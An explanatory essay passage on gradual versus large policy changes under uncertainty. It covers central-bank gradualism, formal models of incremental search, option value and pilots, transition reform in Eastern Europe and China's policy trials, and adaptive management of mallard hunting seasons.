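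Bernanke explained Brainard's argument with a game of miniature golf. A player who leads on the last hole but has an unfamiliar putter should hit the ball softly, since a few short putts will win and one wild shot could lose. But if the hole is on top of a slope and a weak putt rolls back out of bounds, the player should hit harder than usual. Bernanke thought the Fed had faced a similar risk in moving too little during the rate cuts that began in 2001, when it feared that low inflation might turn into falling prices. He noted that it cut rates faster than usual, by 5.5 percentage points in 13 moves by June 2003. He concluded that uncertainty gives no general rule for how fast policy should change, though studies suggested that gradual adjustment normally works better.

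Uncertainty was only one of his reasons. Small steps give a central bank time to see the effects of each one, and they keep it from reacting strongly to early data that statisticians later revise. They also give the Fed more influence over mortgage rates and other long-term rates, which depend on where investors expect short-term rates to go. A two-year rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates investors expect over those two years. If the Fed raises its rate by a quarter of a point and investors expect it to stay there, the two-year rate rises by about a quarter of a point. If they expect another quarter-point rise in each of the next seven quarters, the two-year rate rises by about 1.1 points.

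This last argument has little in common with Lindblom's. Each announced step is small, but investors react to the whole series of steps they expect. The approach also works only if the Fed rarely changes direction. Bernanke pointed out that if the Fed had a reputation for reversing each move at its next meeting, its moves would have almost no effect on long-term rates. A gradualist central bank has a small step size and a short commitment period, but reversing its moves makes later ones less effective.

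It is also unclear how much of the gradualism is deliberate. Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued that the Fed responds promptly to an economy that changes slowly. Bernanke replied that later studies could account for the history of US interest rates only by combining deliberate gradualism with slow changes in the economy.

Inflation made the argument urgent again in 2022. In *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility* (2022), a speech at that year's central bankers' meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank's executive board contrasted a path of caution with a path of determination. She accepted Brainard's principle for uncertainty about how interest rates affect the economy, but named two exceptions. She argued that when interest rates are near their lower limit, a central bank should respond quickly to falling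 inflation, while it still has room to cut them. In her view, it should also respond forcefully when nobody knows how persistent inflation is. She admitted that most central bankers had underestimated that persistence over the previous year and a half.

Schnabel also worried about expectations. Consumers in the euro area had raised their average forecast of medium-term inflation from 3% to almost 5% within a year, and inflation becomes more persistent if people build such forecasts into wages and prices. She thought that removing entrenched inflation would reduce output more than it had in the 1980s, partly because economies had become less sensitive to interest rates. But lower sensitivity also makes it harder to bring inflation down early, so her case depends on a forceful response persuading people that inflation will fall.

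Schnabel wanted central banks to take larger steps and commit themselves for shorter periods. She argued that they should give less guidance about future interest rates, because large and frequent shocks would soon make it wrong.

After the surge, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) of the International Monetary Fund presented evidence of high uncertainty about how wages, profits and prices behave in the euro area. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, they used an estimated model of its economy to calculate a path for interest rates that would insure against inflation proving more persistent than expected. On this path, the central bank raises rates earlier than it would if it fully understood how shocks spread. This supports Schnabel's reasoning, but if inflation would have faded anyway, the early rises reduce output for little benefit. The calculation also cannot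 show how far raising rates earlier would have reduced inflation in 2021–23.

### Bendor's test of Lindblom's claims

*A Model of Muddling Through* (Bendor, 1995) combines local search, repeated attempts and multiple decision-makers in one formal model. In each period, a decision-maker compares the present policy with a single alternative and keeps one of the two. The alternative comes from outside, so the decision-maker never has to list all the options. This makes the model a fair test of incrementalism, which was designed for people who cannot list them all.

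Repeated attempts and multiple decision-makers both help in the model if different areas of policy do not conflict. Repeated attempts help because an official who usually keeps the better of two policies tends to improve policy over time. More decision-makers make finding an improvement more likely. If two independent teams each have a 30% chance of finding one, there is a 51% chance that at least one team will.

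Bendor also proved that both claims hold under certain kinds of conflict between policy areas and fail under others that are just as realistic. Suppose that each change a transport ministry adopts advances its own goals by 3 points but sets the housing ministry's back by 4, and that the reverse is true of the housing ministry's changes. After ten changes by each, both ministries are 10 points worse off, although every change looked like an improvement to the officials who made it. Revisiting the problem more often, or adding teams to look for more such changes, would make things worse faster. This is a serious problem for Lindblom's view that officials can rely on one another to deal with the consequences they neglect.

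Bendor found the least support for the preference for small changes, because the claimed advantage of searching close to present policy fails in many plausible settings. Officials can judge small changes more accurately, but there is also less to gain from them. If half of all small proposals are worth +1 and half −1, and officials judge 95% of them correctly, they gain 0.45 per proposal on average. If large proposals are equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 and officials judge only 70% correctly, they still gain 2 per proposal. Small changes yield more only if officials judge fewer than about 55% of the large ones correctly, which is little better than chance. Small changes compare better, however, if most large proposals are bad, as critics of master plans believe.

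### Bold steps first, small steps later

Steven Callander, a political economist, starts from Lindblom's premise that results become less predictable the further a policy moves from what people have tried. *Searching for Good Policies* (Callander 2008) places policies along a line, and nobody knows a policy's outcome until a government tries it. Outcomes along the line follow a *Brownian path*, a jagged random curve. The curve's average slope, called the drift, is known, but outcomes vary randomly around that trend, so a change in the right direction can still make things worse.

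In the model, two candidates compete at each election, and both offer the policy that the median voter prefers, so the result is the same as if the median voter alone chose the policy. Voters care only about the coming term. Once a government adopts a policy, everyone sees its outcome exactly.

Suppose the present outcome is a distance G from the ideal. A step of size x is expected to reduce the gap by dx, where d is the size of the drift, and it adds a variance of σ²x. The voter's expected loss is

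(G − dx)² + σ²x

Setting the derivative to zero gives an expected remaining gap of G − dx = σ²/(2d). Callander calls this gap α (a different quantity from the α that measures the persistence of inflation), so the best step is (G − α)/d. If G is 10, d is 1 and σ² is 4, then α is 2 and the best step is 8, which reduces the expected loss from 100 to 36. A step of 10 would give an expected loss of 40, because the last two units add more loss through risk than they remove by closing the gap. If the initial gap is 2 or less, voters keep the current policy.

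Callander's voters and Brainard's government both stop short of the target. In Brainard's model, risk grows with the square of the step, so the government always takes the same fraction of the full step. Callander's voters always stop the same distance short, because in that model risk grows in proportion to the step. The table uses the numbers from the two worked examples.

| Gap to close | Best step, Brainard | Best step, Callander |
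|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 80 | 98 |

So Callander accepts Lindblom's premise but not his conclusion. When results are unpredictable, the best response is a large change if things are going badly and no change if they are going tolerably. Taking small steps does not make the final outcome any safer. Suppose two governments start with a gap of 10, and one takes eight steps of 1 while the other takes a single step of 8 and stays there. Both face the same uncertainty about where they will end. Over eight terms, if neither reacts to what it sees, the expected total loss is 428 for the small steps and 288 for the single step. The slower government learns more on the way, which could make up the difference if it used the information.

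Early in a search, all the outcomes so far lie on the same side of the ideal, and voters keep moving in one direction, often boldly. The next phase begins when a step overshoots. Suppose the step of 8 turns a gap of +10 into one of −6. Outcomes change continuously with policy, so some policy between the two must produce the ideal outcome, and voters look for it there. The best next policy is at 5.14, a step back of 2.86. From then on, each experiment falls between two known policies, and the steps tend to shrink. Voters also become harder to satisfy. They would have settled for a gap of 2 at the start, but the two known points imply a steeper slope, which makes pursuing further improvement less risky.

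*Dealing with complexity* (2015), a simulation study of problem-solving in complex systems, found a similar order. It examines how much of a system a problem-solver should consider at once. Expanding the search in smaller steps could improve the final result, but larger steps did no harm as long as they came early. These steps expand the part of the system being considered rather than change policy, so the study supports Callander only indirectly.

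### How a short-sighted search gets stuck

A search can also end far from the ideal. Suppose the gap at the start is only 3, with the same drift and variance. The best first step is 1, which should reduce the gap to 2, but instead it widens the gap to 4. Another step, of 2, would have an expected loss of 12. Returning to the original policy has a certain loss of 9, so voters go back. Nothing they have learned would change their minds at the next election, so the gap stays at 3 for good. There is about a 27% chance that the first step leaves a gap above 3.25, which is large enough to make voters go back.

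The voters in this example are well represented and know that a better policy exists somewhere, but they reject the step because the expected loss from searching would come now and most of the benefit would come after the next election. The step has about a 60% chance of producing a gap smaller than 3, and it would raise the expected loss by 3 for one term. Voters could keep the new policy if it succeeded and return to the old one if it failed, so they would gain about 3.7 on average in every later term. If they gave even one later term the same weight as the present one, they would take the step. Callander notes that a search can still get stuck however little voters discount the future, though that takes worse luck.

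Callander ran 10,000 simulated searches for each of ten starting gaps, using the same drift and variance. Between 17% and 50% of the searches got stuck, depending on the starting gap. Most searches were short. From a gap of 10, voters changed policy about three times on average before settling. The final loss dropped sharply when the starting gap went from 5 to 10, so it did not rise steadily with the gap. A mediocre policy can do more lasting damage than a terrible one because voters return to it more readily.

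Electoral politics can make a society more or less willing to experiment. If some people don't vote when no candidate appeals to them, a risky proposal loses support faster than a familiar one, and the society experiments less. Parties that are unsure what voters want offer different policies, which the median voter dislikes in any one election. But Callander (2011) argues in *Searching for Good Policies* that these differences between parties improve policy over time because they keep the search for better policies going.

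Callander assumes that voters know more than most governments do, including the drift. If the drift is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the best first step from a gap of 10 falls from 8 to 6.4, which is Brainard's 20% reduction on top of Callander's. The gap at which voters start to act is still 2, so doubt about a policy's strength shortens the first step but doesn't justify staying put.

The path also has no sudden jumps. Callander points out that jumps would make experiments riskier and could leave no good policy between two bad ones. Voters can also always return to an old policy and get its old outcome back. This does not affect the size of their first step, because they care only about the coming term. A government that cared about later terms would have to consider whether it could reverse a step, and would have good reason to avoid a step of 8 that it could not reverse.

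## Why it can pay to try a policy in a form that can be undone

Callander's voters can always return to an old policy and get its old results back, but many real decisions cannot be undone. If a government floods a wild valley to make a reservoir and later learns that people valued the valley more than the electricity, it cannot restore the valley. A government that leaves the valley alone can still build the dam if it later learns that people value the electricity more.

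Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this difference gives waiting a value of its own. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion separately that year. *Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Let x be the net benefit of the dam, which nobody knows yet. A government that must decide today builds if the average of x is positive, so it can expect max(E(x), 0). A government that can learn x first builds only if x itself turns out to be positive, so it can expect E(max(x, 0)). The difference is the option value:

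option value = E(max(x, 0)) − max(E(x), 0)

Option value is never negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if nothing the government might learn would change its decision. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, since both terms are simple averages. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation misses option value because it compares "build now" with "never build" and leaves out "decide later".

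Firms deciding whether to build a factory face the same problem. Bernanke concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. Pindyck argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that most investment involves this choice, because firms can't get their money back and can usually delay.

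Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed the theory in a 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their basic model, a project costs I to build and is worth V, which fluctuates at random with a standard deviation of σ a year. If the interest rate is r and the firm forgoes income of rV for each year it waits, it should invest only when V reaches I × β/(β − 1), where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²). If r is 4% and σ is 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ is 10%, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost. Under the textbook rule, the firm would invest as soon as V exceeds I.

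This extra caution comes from irreversibility. According to *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, uncertainty has no effect on when a firm should invest if it can fully reverse the investment. The case for holding back also has exceptions when the investment can be of any size. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less consumption at one time in exchange for more at another. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice, since a government that puts off controlling pollution until it knows more may lose a lake for good, while acting now may only waste money on filters.

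### When a pilot is worth its cost

Suppose a project will either gain 10 or lose 8, with equal chance, and nobody can undo it once it starts. Launching it now is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 on average. If a pilot costing 1 would reveal which outcome would occur, the government could run the pilot first and launch the project only if it would gain. Starting with the pilot is therefore worth ½ × 10 − 1 = 4 on average.

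A less reliable pilot can be worse than none. If the pilot gives the right answer only 60% of the time, a project with a good result has a 60% chance of being good, so going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. After a bad result, going ahead is worth −0.8, so the government stops. Good results come half the time, so the whole plan is worth ½ × 2.8 − 1 = 0.4, which is less than launching without a pilot.

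More generally, if the pilot is right with probability q and the government follows its result, the plan is worth 9q − 5. The pilot has to be right two-thirds of the time to match an immediate launch. If it is right less than about 56% of the time, the government should launch whatever the result, so the money spent on the pilot is wasted.

Even a perfect pilot is of little use if the government cannot act on what it learns. By the time a bad result comes in, ministers may have promised the policy to voters, or the people who benefited from the pilot may be lobbying to extend it. The table shows how much this matters.

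| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now, with no way back | 1 |
| Perfect pilot, and the government follows the result | 4 |
| Pilot that is right 60% of the time | 0.4 |
| Perfect pilot, but half of bad projects go ahead anyway | 2 |
| Perfect pilot, but every project goes ahead anyway | 0 |
| Full launch that the government can undo for a total loss of 2 | 4 |

Under the last plan, the government launches the whole project without a pilot, keeps it if it works, and undoes it if it doesn't, losing 2 instead of 8. So a large step that can be undone at a small loss can be as good as a small trial of a permanent one. But the loss from undoing a policy often grows with time, as people move house, retrain or sign contracts on the assumption that it will last. A full launch is therefore safer when its faults show up quickly.

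### Reforming an economy all at once or in stages

After 1989, the governments of Eastern Europe had to free prices, stabilise their currencies, privatise state firms and build courts and banks for a market economy. Economists disagreed fiercely over whether to do this all at once, in a "big bang", or in stages. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) used a formal model to compare the two approaches.

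What matters most in the model is *aggregate uncertainty*, which means that nobody knows whether the economy as a whole will gain or lose. A government has two reforms to make and can introduce them together or one after the other. *Transition*, a set of university lecture slides, splits the difference between the two strategies into three parts:

gain from gradualism = option value of early reversal − interim suffering − cost of delay

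Suppose, as before, that a package of two reforms is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8, and can't be undone once both are in place. The first reform alone reveals which it will be, and undoing it at that point would lose 1. People lose 0.5 while they wait for the second reform, because half a reform works badly. Later gains and losses count for 10% less because of the delay. The gradual strategy is then worth −0.5 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 − ½ × 1) = 3.55, compared with 1 for the big bang. The chance to turn back early adds 3.15, while the loss during the wait subtracts 0.5 and the delay subtracts 0.1.

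If people learn nothing from the first reform, the gradual strategy is worth only −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, and the big bang is better. According to the slides, the big bang is also always at least as good as gradualism if everyone knows how the economy will do and is unsure only about who will win and who will lose.

Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual reform may also be easier to start. If the package would either gain 8 or lose 10, it is worth −1 on average, and voters would reject it if it were introduced all at once. In stages, with the other numbers unchanged, it is worth 2.65, and voters can accept it because they can abandon it before most of the loss occurs.

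But if a policy can be undone, voters may repeal it even when it does more good than harm. Suppose 40% of people will gain 3 each from a reform and 60% will lose 1 each, and nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. The average gain is 0.6, so everyone supports the reform. Once it is in place, the 60% who lost want to repeal it. For this sort of reason, many advocates of rapid reform hoped to use the brief period of goodwill after communism fell to make reforms that later majorities could not undo.

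### When half a reform is worse than none

The main argument for the big bang was that reforms depend on one another. Free prices do little good if state firms know that the government will cover their losses, and private ownership is worth little without courts to protect it. If part of a package works badly on its own, a trial of that part may not show how well the whole package would work.

In Dewatripont and Roland's model, this dependence can help the gradual reformer. *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* (Roland, 2001) explains that if nobody wants to stop halfway, voters must choose between going forward and going back. Those who liked the first reform will accept a less popular second one to keep what they have gained. The government should therefore begin with the reforms most likely to turn out well, because beginning with a painful one risks a backlash that ends the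 programme.

Roland also points out a contradiction in the case for the big bang. Its supporters argued that reforms are useless unless they are introduced together, and also that partial reform would stall because the groups who profit from it would block the rest. If partial reform is so bad that no country can stay with it, it cannot stall. Supporters could reply that partial reform may be terrible for most people but very profitable for a few who are powerful enough to keep it in place.

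Gradualism is harder to defend for price reform. If a government announces that it will free prices in stages, shopkeepers and factories have a reason to hold goods back until they can charge more. Shortages get worse, and the public concludes that the reform is failing. *Should price reform proceed gradually or in a "big bang"?* calls this a strong argument against freeing prices gradually. The first stage gives misleading information about the reform because people are reacting to the stage they expect next.

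Reversible policies also give other people an option value in waiting, which can discourage them from acting. A firm that thinks the government may soon abandon its reforms has good reason to wait before building a factory. Even so, Dewatripont and Roland found that gradualism may raise investment, because it can reduce the value of waiting. A firm that invests after the first reform has succeeded knows more than one deciding on the first day of a big-bang reform. In an earlier discussion paper with the same title, Dewatripont and Roland added that a strong investment response may make the reforms harder to reverse later. A policy can thus start out easy to undo and become harder to undo as evidence in its favour builds up, which is roughly what a cautious government would want.

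### What happened after communism

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for free markets, compared the former communist countries more than 25 years after the Berlin Wall fell. It found that early and rapid reformers had shorter recessions than gradual ones, recovered much sooner, and did better on GDP per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index. This contradicts the gradualists' warning that fast reform would cause the most suffering.

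But the fast reformers had other advantages. Roland argues that Central Europeans accepted the hardship of reform partly because they hoped to join the European Union, and that turning back would have meant losing that chance. Russians had no such prospect. A comparison of fast and slow reformers is therefore partly a comparison of countries close to the EU with countries far from it, and the effects of speed and closeness are hard to separate in the data. Roland also objects to blaming every failure on too little reform, since political opposition often determines how much a government can do.

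The labels are also rough. Poland, the standard example of shock therapy, freed most prices in January 1990 and cut subsidies from 16% of GDP to 7%, but it put off mass privatisation for years and sold state firms gradually. Slovenia was cautious about privatisation and liberalisation, while Estonia did nearly everything quickly, and both countries were in the first wave of applicants to the EU.

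Russia is the best evidence for the danger of irreversible steps. Its government freed prices in January 1992 and had privatised most large firms by the end of 1994, deliberately making the change hard to reverse in order to protect reform. According to Roland, the businessmen who gained most became powerful enough to block tax reform, stronger law enforcement and secure property rights for everyone else. As a result, a bad version of reform became hard to correct. Supporters of rapid reform can reply that Russia did not stabilise its currency until 1995, so it never carried out the full package.

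Roland, who helped to build the gradualist model, concedes that Central Europe's experience broadly supports the strategy of using a moment of goodwill to push reforms through. He thinks the evidence counts against the rapid reformers' confidence about results. Economists did not predict the large fall in output after governments freed prices, or the stripping of assets from privatised firms in Russia and the Czech Republic. Most gradualists did not predict them either, but their strategy allowed for mistakes.

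### How China tries out policies

China is the gradualists' favourite example. It began by giving collective farmland back to individual households to work, which raised rural incomes quickly and built support for harder reforms to state industry. Dewatripont and Roland recommend this order, but they published their model well after the reforms, so the match is a weak test of the model. China also freed prices on two tracks. A steelworks still had to deliver its planned quota at the official price, but could sell anything beyond that at the market price. Buyers who relied on cheap planned steel kept getting it, so the market could grow without anyone losing much.

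It is hard to say how much of China's growth came from gradualism. In 1978 most Chinese workers were farmers, while Russia and Poland had to shrink large industries that could not compete. China also kept its government, whereas Russia began its reforms as the Soviet state was collapsing.

Sebastian Heilmann, a political scientist, calls China's method of testing policies "experimentation under hierarchy". A central ministry publishes guidelines for a new policy and either picks a few places to try it or invites volunteers. Local governments then write their own plans. If the ministry likes the results, it extends the trial in waves, promotes some of the sites as models, and makes the policy national. If not, the trial usually stops spreading. Officials seldom cancel a trial openly, which spares them embarrassment but makes it harder to learn from the failure.

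In *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008), Heilmann applies this account to state-owned firms. Until the mid-1990s, officials repeatedly experimented with bonuses, budgets and company structures while leaving the firms' privileges alone. Heilmann accepts that this was economically wasteful, but argues that it gave officials and managers practice with new methods and weakened ideological opposition, which made much bigger changes possible when the Asian financial crisis and China's entry into the World Trade Organization forced officials to act. Since outside pressure set off those changes, it is uncertain how much the earlier trials contributed.

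Other researchers think this account gives the centre too much credit. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* argues that many important reforms began with farmers, entrepreneurs and junior officials. It finds that changes from below were associated with faster productivity growth, and changes from above with faster capital accumulation. This is a correlation, but it matters for the theory because a centre that tests only its own ideas may never learn about better ones. The balance between central and local initiative may also have shifted under Xi Jinping. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, describe a pattern in which the centre issues a document that prompts local governments to write policies along the lines it has set and then report back on their experience.

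### Trials in favourable places

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) is the most thorough study of these trials. It draws on 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identifies 633 experiments, run by 98 central ministries and commissions. About 46% of the policies never became national, so the government was willing to drop a large share of what it tried, even though the centre had approved every trial in the data. For about 31% of the experiments, however, the centre had set a timetable for national roll-out before the trial began, which left less room for the results to affect the decision.

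China's planning commission instructs ministries to choose representative sites. Wang and Yang compared the places in each trial with places outside it and found that the trial sites were richer on average in 80.7% of the experiments. They trace almost half of this bias to politics. Local leaders with better chances of promotion took part in more trials, and a province received 28.8% more trials from a ministry when the minister had previously worked there. Places with recent unrest were less likely to take part.

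Local leaders also tried harder during a trial than other leaders did later. Each extra experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant area by about 5%, but when a policy went national, places outside the trial showed no such increase. Leaders in the trial had good reason to spend more, because taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, while taking part in a failed one was not.

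A careful central government could correct for all this. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking at counties that received windfalls from land sales during a trial, for reasons unrelated to the policy. When a windfall doubled a county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The government seems to have credited the policy with some of the effects of the money. In the version published in 2025, Wang and Yang describe the central government as "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the results.

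On average, a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller in the rest of the country than in the trial sites. A policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in a trial could be expected to add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Places that resembled the trial sites gained more from the national policies, so trials in rich areas probably widened the gap between regions.

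This kind of bias can wipe out the benefit of a pilot. Suppose the pilot in the earlier example approves every good project but also three-quarters of the bad ones, because officials choose easy sites and spend extra money on them. It is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × ¾ × 8 − 1 = 1, the same as launching with no pilot. But a trial biased toward approval can still stop the worst policies, and Wang and Yang did not estimate what would have happened if China had skipped its trials, so their results do not show that the trials did more harm than good.

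Governments also want two things from a trial that conflict with each other, support for the policy and evidence of whether it works. Dewatripont and Roland advise reformers to start where they are likely to get good news, because good news builds support. But a government learns nothing from a trial that will bring good news whether or not the policy works. A ministry that needs both could start in a favourable place to win support, and then test the policy in ordinary places, with ordinary budgets, before deciding whether to extend it nationwide.

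One Chinese experiment followed roughly this path. It let provinces deal directly with counties on money matters, bypassing the cities in between, and reached more than 1,100 counties between 2003 and 2013. As a group, the early counties were much richer than average, and richer counties benefited. Later waves moved to poorer counties, where growth suffered, as it had in the poorer counties that joined early. Wang and Yang estimate that a national roll-out would have had no net effect on growth, because gains in some counties would have cancelled losses in others. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without making the policy national. If it had decided after the first two years, it would have judged the policy on a sample tilted towards the counties where it worked.

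## How adaptive management learns from its own actions

China's central government credited some of its policies with growth that had come from land sales. Adaptive management is meant to prevent such mistakes by having managers write down what each rival explanation predicts before they act. They then compare the predictions with what happens and put more weight on the explanation that predicted better. Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, contrasts this with trial and error, in which managers try one thing and, if it fails, try another.

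Williams divides adaptive management into two phases. In the first, managers and the people affected agree on objectives, list the actions they are willing to take, build models of how the system might respond, and plan how to monitor it. In the second, managers repeatedly choose an action, monitor the result, and update their confidence in each model.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has used this cycle to set duck hunting rules every year since 1995. Johnson, Fackler and colleagues (2016), in *State-Dependent Resource Harvesting with Lagged Information about System States*, describe how it worked for mallards in the middle of the continent. The Service aimed to maximize the average harvest over an unlimited future, giving distant years the same weight as near ones. It also wanted at least 8.5 million mallards each spring, so it scaled down the value of any harvest expected to leave fewer.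 For example, a harvest of 1 million ducks expected to leave 6.8 million counted as only 800,000.

The Service allowed itself four actions: a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season. In 2015 it estimated that hunters would kill about 1% of adult males in a closed season, 6% in a restrictive one, 10% in a moderate one and 11% in a liberal one.

Its rival models came from two old disagreements. Some biologists thought that deaths from hunting add to natural deaths (the *additive* hypothesis). Others thought that when hunters thin the population, the remaining ducks survive better, so moderate hunting leaves the yearly survival rate unchanged (the *compensatory* hypothesis). Biologists also disagreed about how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Combining two answers to each question gave four models, each with a starting weight of 0.25. According to *Accumulating evidence in ecology*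 (Nichols, Kendall and Boomer, 2019), managers turned to adaptive management because decades of separate studies had failed to settle the argument about hunting.

The disagreement affected which hunting season managers should choose. Under the compensatory models, a liberal season was best however few ducks there were, because even liberal hunting killed too few to lower the survival rate. The additive models favoured tighter rules when ducks or breeding ponds were scarce. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, limit the method to cases like this, where uncertainty leaves managers unsure which action to prefer and they face the same decision repeatedly.

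Each year the Service calculated which season had the highest expected value, given the numbers of ducks and ponds and the current weight on each model. Surveyors counted the ducks the following spring, and analysts compared the count with each model's prediction, updated the weights and used them for the next choice.

### Updating the weights

The update follows Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The new weight of model k is

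q′(k) = q(k)·P_k(x′) / Σ_j q(j)·P_j(x′)

Here q(k) is the old weight of model k, x′ is the new count, and P_k(x′) is the probability of that count under model k. Dividing by the sum over all the models makes the new weights add up to 1.

Suppose two models have equal weights. One predicts 9 million ducks and the other predicts 7 million. Surveyors count 8.4 million, with a standard error of 1 million. If errors follow a bell curve, P, the likelihood of that count under a given model, is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the size of the miss in standard errors. The first model missed by 0.6 standard errors, which gives 0.835, and the second missed by 1.4, which gives 0.375. The first model's new weight is 0.835/(0.835 + 0.375), or about 0.69, and the second's is about 0.31.

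One survey provides little evidence about which model is better. If each model's prediction were off by the same amount every year, the first model's weight would reach 0.83 after two years and 0.98 after five. A survey with a standard error of 2 million would raise that weight only to 0.55 in the first year. If both models had predicted 8 million, the weights would not have changed, however accurate the survey.

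The weights also show only how the models compare with one another. If surveyors had counted 12 million ducks, the first model would have missed by three standard errors and the second by five, and the first model's weight would have risen to 0.9997. A manager who looked only at the weights would be almost certain of a model that had just failed badly. When every model in a set is poor, the weights may swing for years, which Nichols and colleagues regard as a sign that managers need better models.

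### Passive and active learning

An action has a *dual effect* because it changes both the system and what the manager knows about it. A manager who closes the hunting season has more ducks the next spring and learns how well ducks survive without hunting. The two forms of adaptive management differ in whether the manager considers this learning when choosing an action.

Williams and Brown (2023), in *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis*, state the active form as

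V(x, q) = max over a of [ R(a | x, q) + λ Σ P(x′ | x, a, q)·V(x′, q′) ]

V is the value of being in state x (the number of ducks, say) with weights q on the models. The manager chooses the action a that maximizes the immediate return, R, plus λ times the sum, which is the average value of the states that might follow. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the manager cares about next year compared with this year. The passive form is the same except that it ends in V(x′, q). The passive manager also updates the weights once the results come in, but chooses each action as if the weights would never change.

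Williams (2011), in *Passive and active adaptive management*, illustrates the two forms with a wildlife refuge whose managers draw down the water in its ponds. To see how much the difference can matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that draining the ponds late feeds 10,000 ducks a year whichever of two models is right. Draining them early feeds 14,000 if model A is right and 4,000 if model B is right. If the manager gives the models equal weight, early draining averages 9,000, so a passive manager drains late. Both models predict the same result from late draining, so the weights stay equal and the manager drains late every year.

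The active manager drains early once. This feeds 1,000 fewer ducks on average in the first year, but it reveals which model is right, which gives the manager an even chance of feeding 4,000 more ducks in every later year. Over ten years, the active manager can expect to feed 117,000 ducks and the passive manager 100,000. A manager who knew the right model from the start could expect to feed 120,000.

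A manager who counted only this year's ducks would never drain early, because all the benefit comes later. The active form therefore needs a long valuation horizon, even though the manager reconsiders the decision every spring. A long horizon is not enough by itself, because a passive manager may care just as much about the tenth year and still drain late every time if the calculation assumes that today's uncertainty will never change.

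Testing a management action, like running a policy pilot, is worth less if the results are unreliable. *Efficient Use of Information in Adaptive Management* finds something similar for golden eagles, whose nest sites managers can protect by restricting recreation. When managers learned only from whether eagles occupied a site, active and passive adaptive management called for almost the same number of restrictions. Learning from records of which nests had succeeded as well could raise the value of management by over 4%.

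Learning can also require actions that a conservation agency would hate to take. Nichols and colleagues imagine a species living at 40 of 50 sites. Scientists are unsure whether it dies out at 10% or 30% of occupied sites, and whether it colonises 30% or 40% of empty ones. With only ten empty sites, they would expect three new colonies at the lower colonisation rate and four at the higher, which are hard to tell apart. If they wiped the species out at 20 sites, there would be 30 empty ones, and they would expect nine or twelve. Nichols and colleagues find that this tends to be the better experiment when scientists are already fairly sure of the extinction rate. Their calculation considers only learning and gives no weight to the lost populations.

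The active form is also much harder to calculate, because it must assign a value to every possible set of weights. For the four mallard models, dividing the weights into steps of 0.1 gives 286 sets, which raises the number of cases from roughly 9,000 combinations of ducks and ponds to more than two million. *Uncertainty, learning, and the optimal management of wildlife* (Williams 2001) treats the passive form as a simplification of the active one that may be efficient even though it is not optimal. Johnson and colleagues report that the passive form often does only slightly worse. It can do much worse when managers learn nothing from the action that looks best today, as in the refuge example.

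### Thirty years of duck seasons

The mallard programme used the passive form. After twenty years, the weights had moved as follows:

| Effect of hunting | Effect of crowding on breeding | Weight in 1995 | Weight in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Weak | 0.25 | 0.686 |
| Compensatory | Weak | 0.25 | 0.302 |
| Additive | Strong | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| Compensatory | Strong | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The evidence was nearly conclusive that crowding has a weak effect on breeding, with 99% of the weight on that hypothesis. The dispute over hunting was older and more heated, and the weight on the additive hypothesis had risen only from 50% to 70%.

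One reason is that the seasons hardly varied. Brett Leach of the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission says that liberal 60-day seasons have been in place since 1995, in good years and bad. Calculations from the models in Johnson and colleagues' paper put adult male survival in a year with a liberal season at about 68% under the additive hypothesis and 65% under the compensatory hypothesis. With a closed season, the figures would be 78% and 65%. A year without hunting would therefore make the gap between the two predictions more than four times as wide, but hunters would lose a season. The Service also updated the weights from the total number of ducks, which depends on breeding as well as survival, so a difference of three percentage points was easy to miss.

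The models may also have been wrong. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, the programme identified the right model within about 20 years whenever that model was one of the four. Since no model had become dominant by 2015, they suspected that none of the four was close enough to the truth.

According to *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), its report for the 2025 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service now re-estimates the main features of the mallard population each year with an *integrated population model*, which combines several kinds of data in one analysis. Managers can then learn by narrowing a range of possible survival and breeding rates instead of choosing among a few fixed models. With 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds, the best choice for 2025 was again a liberal season.

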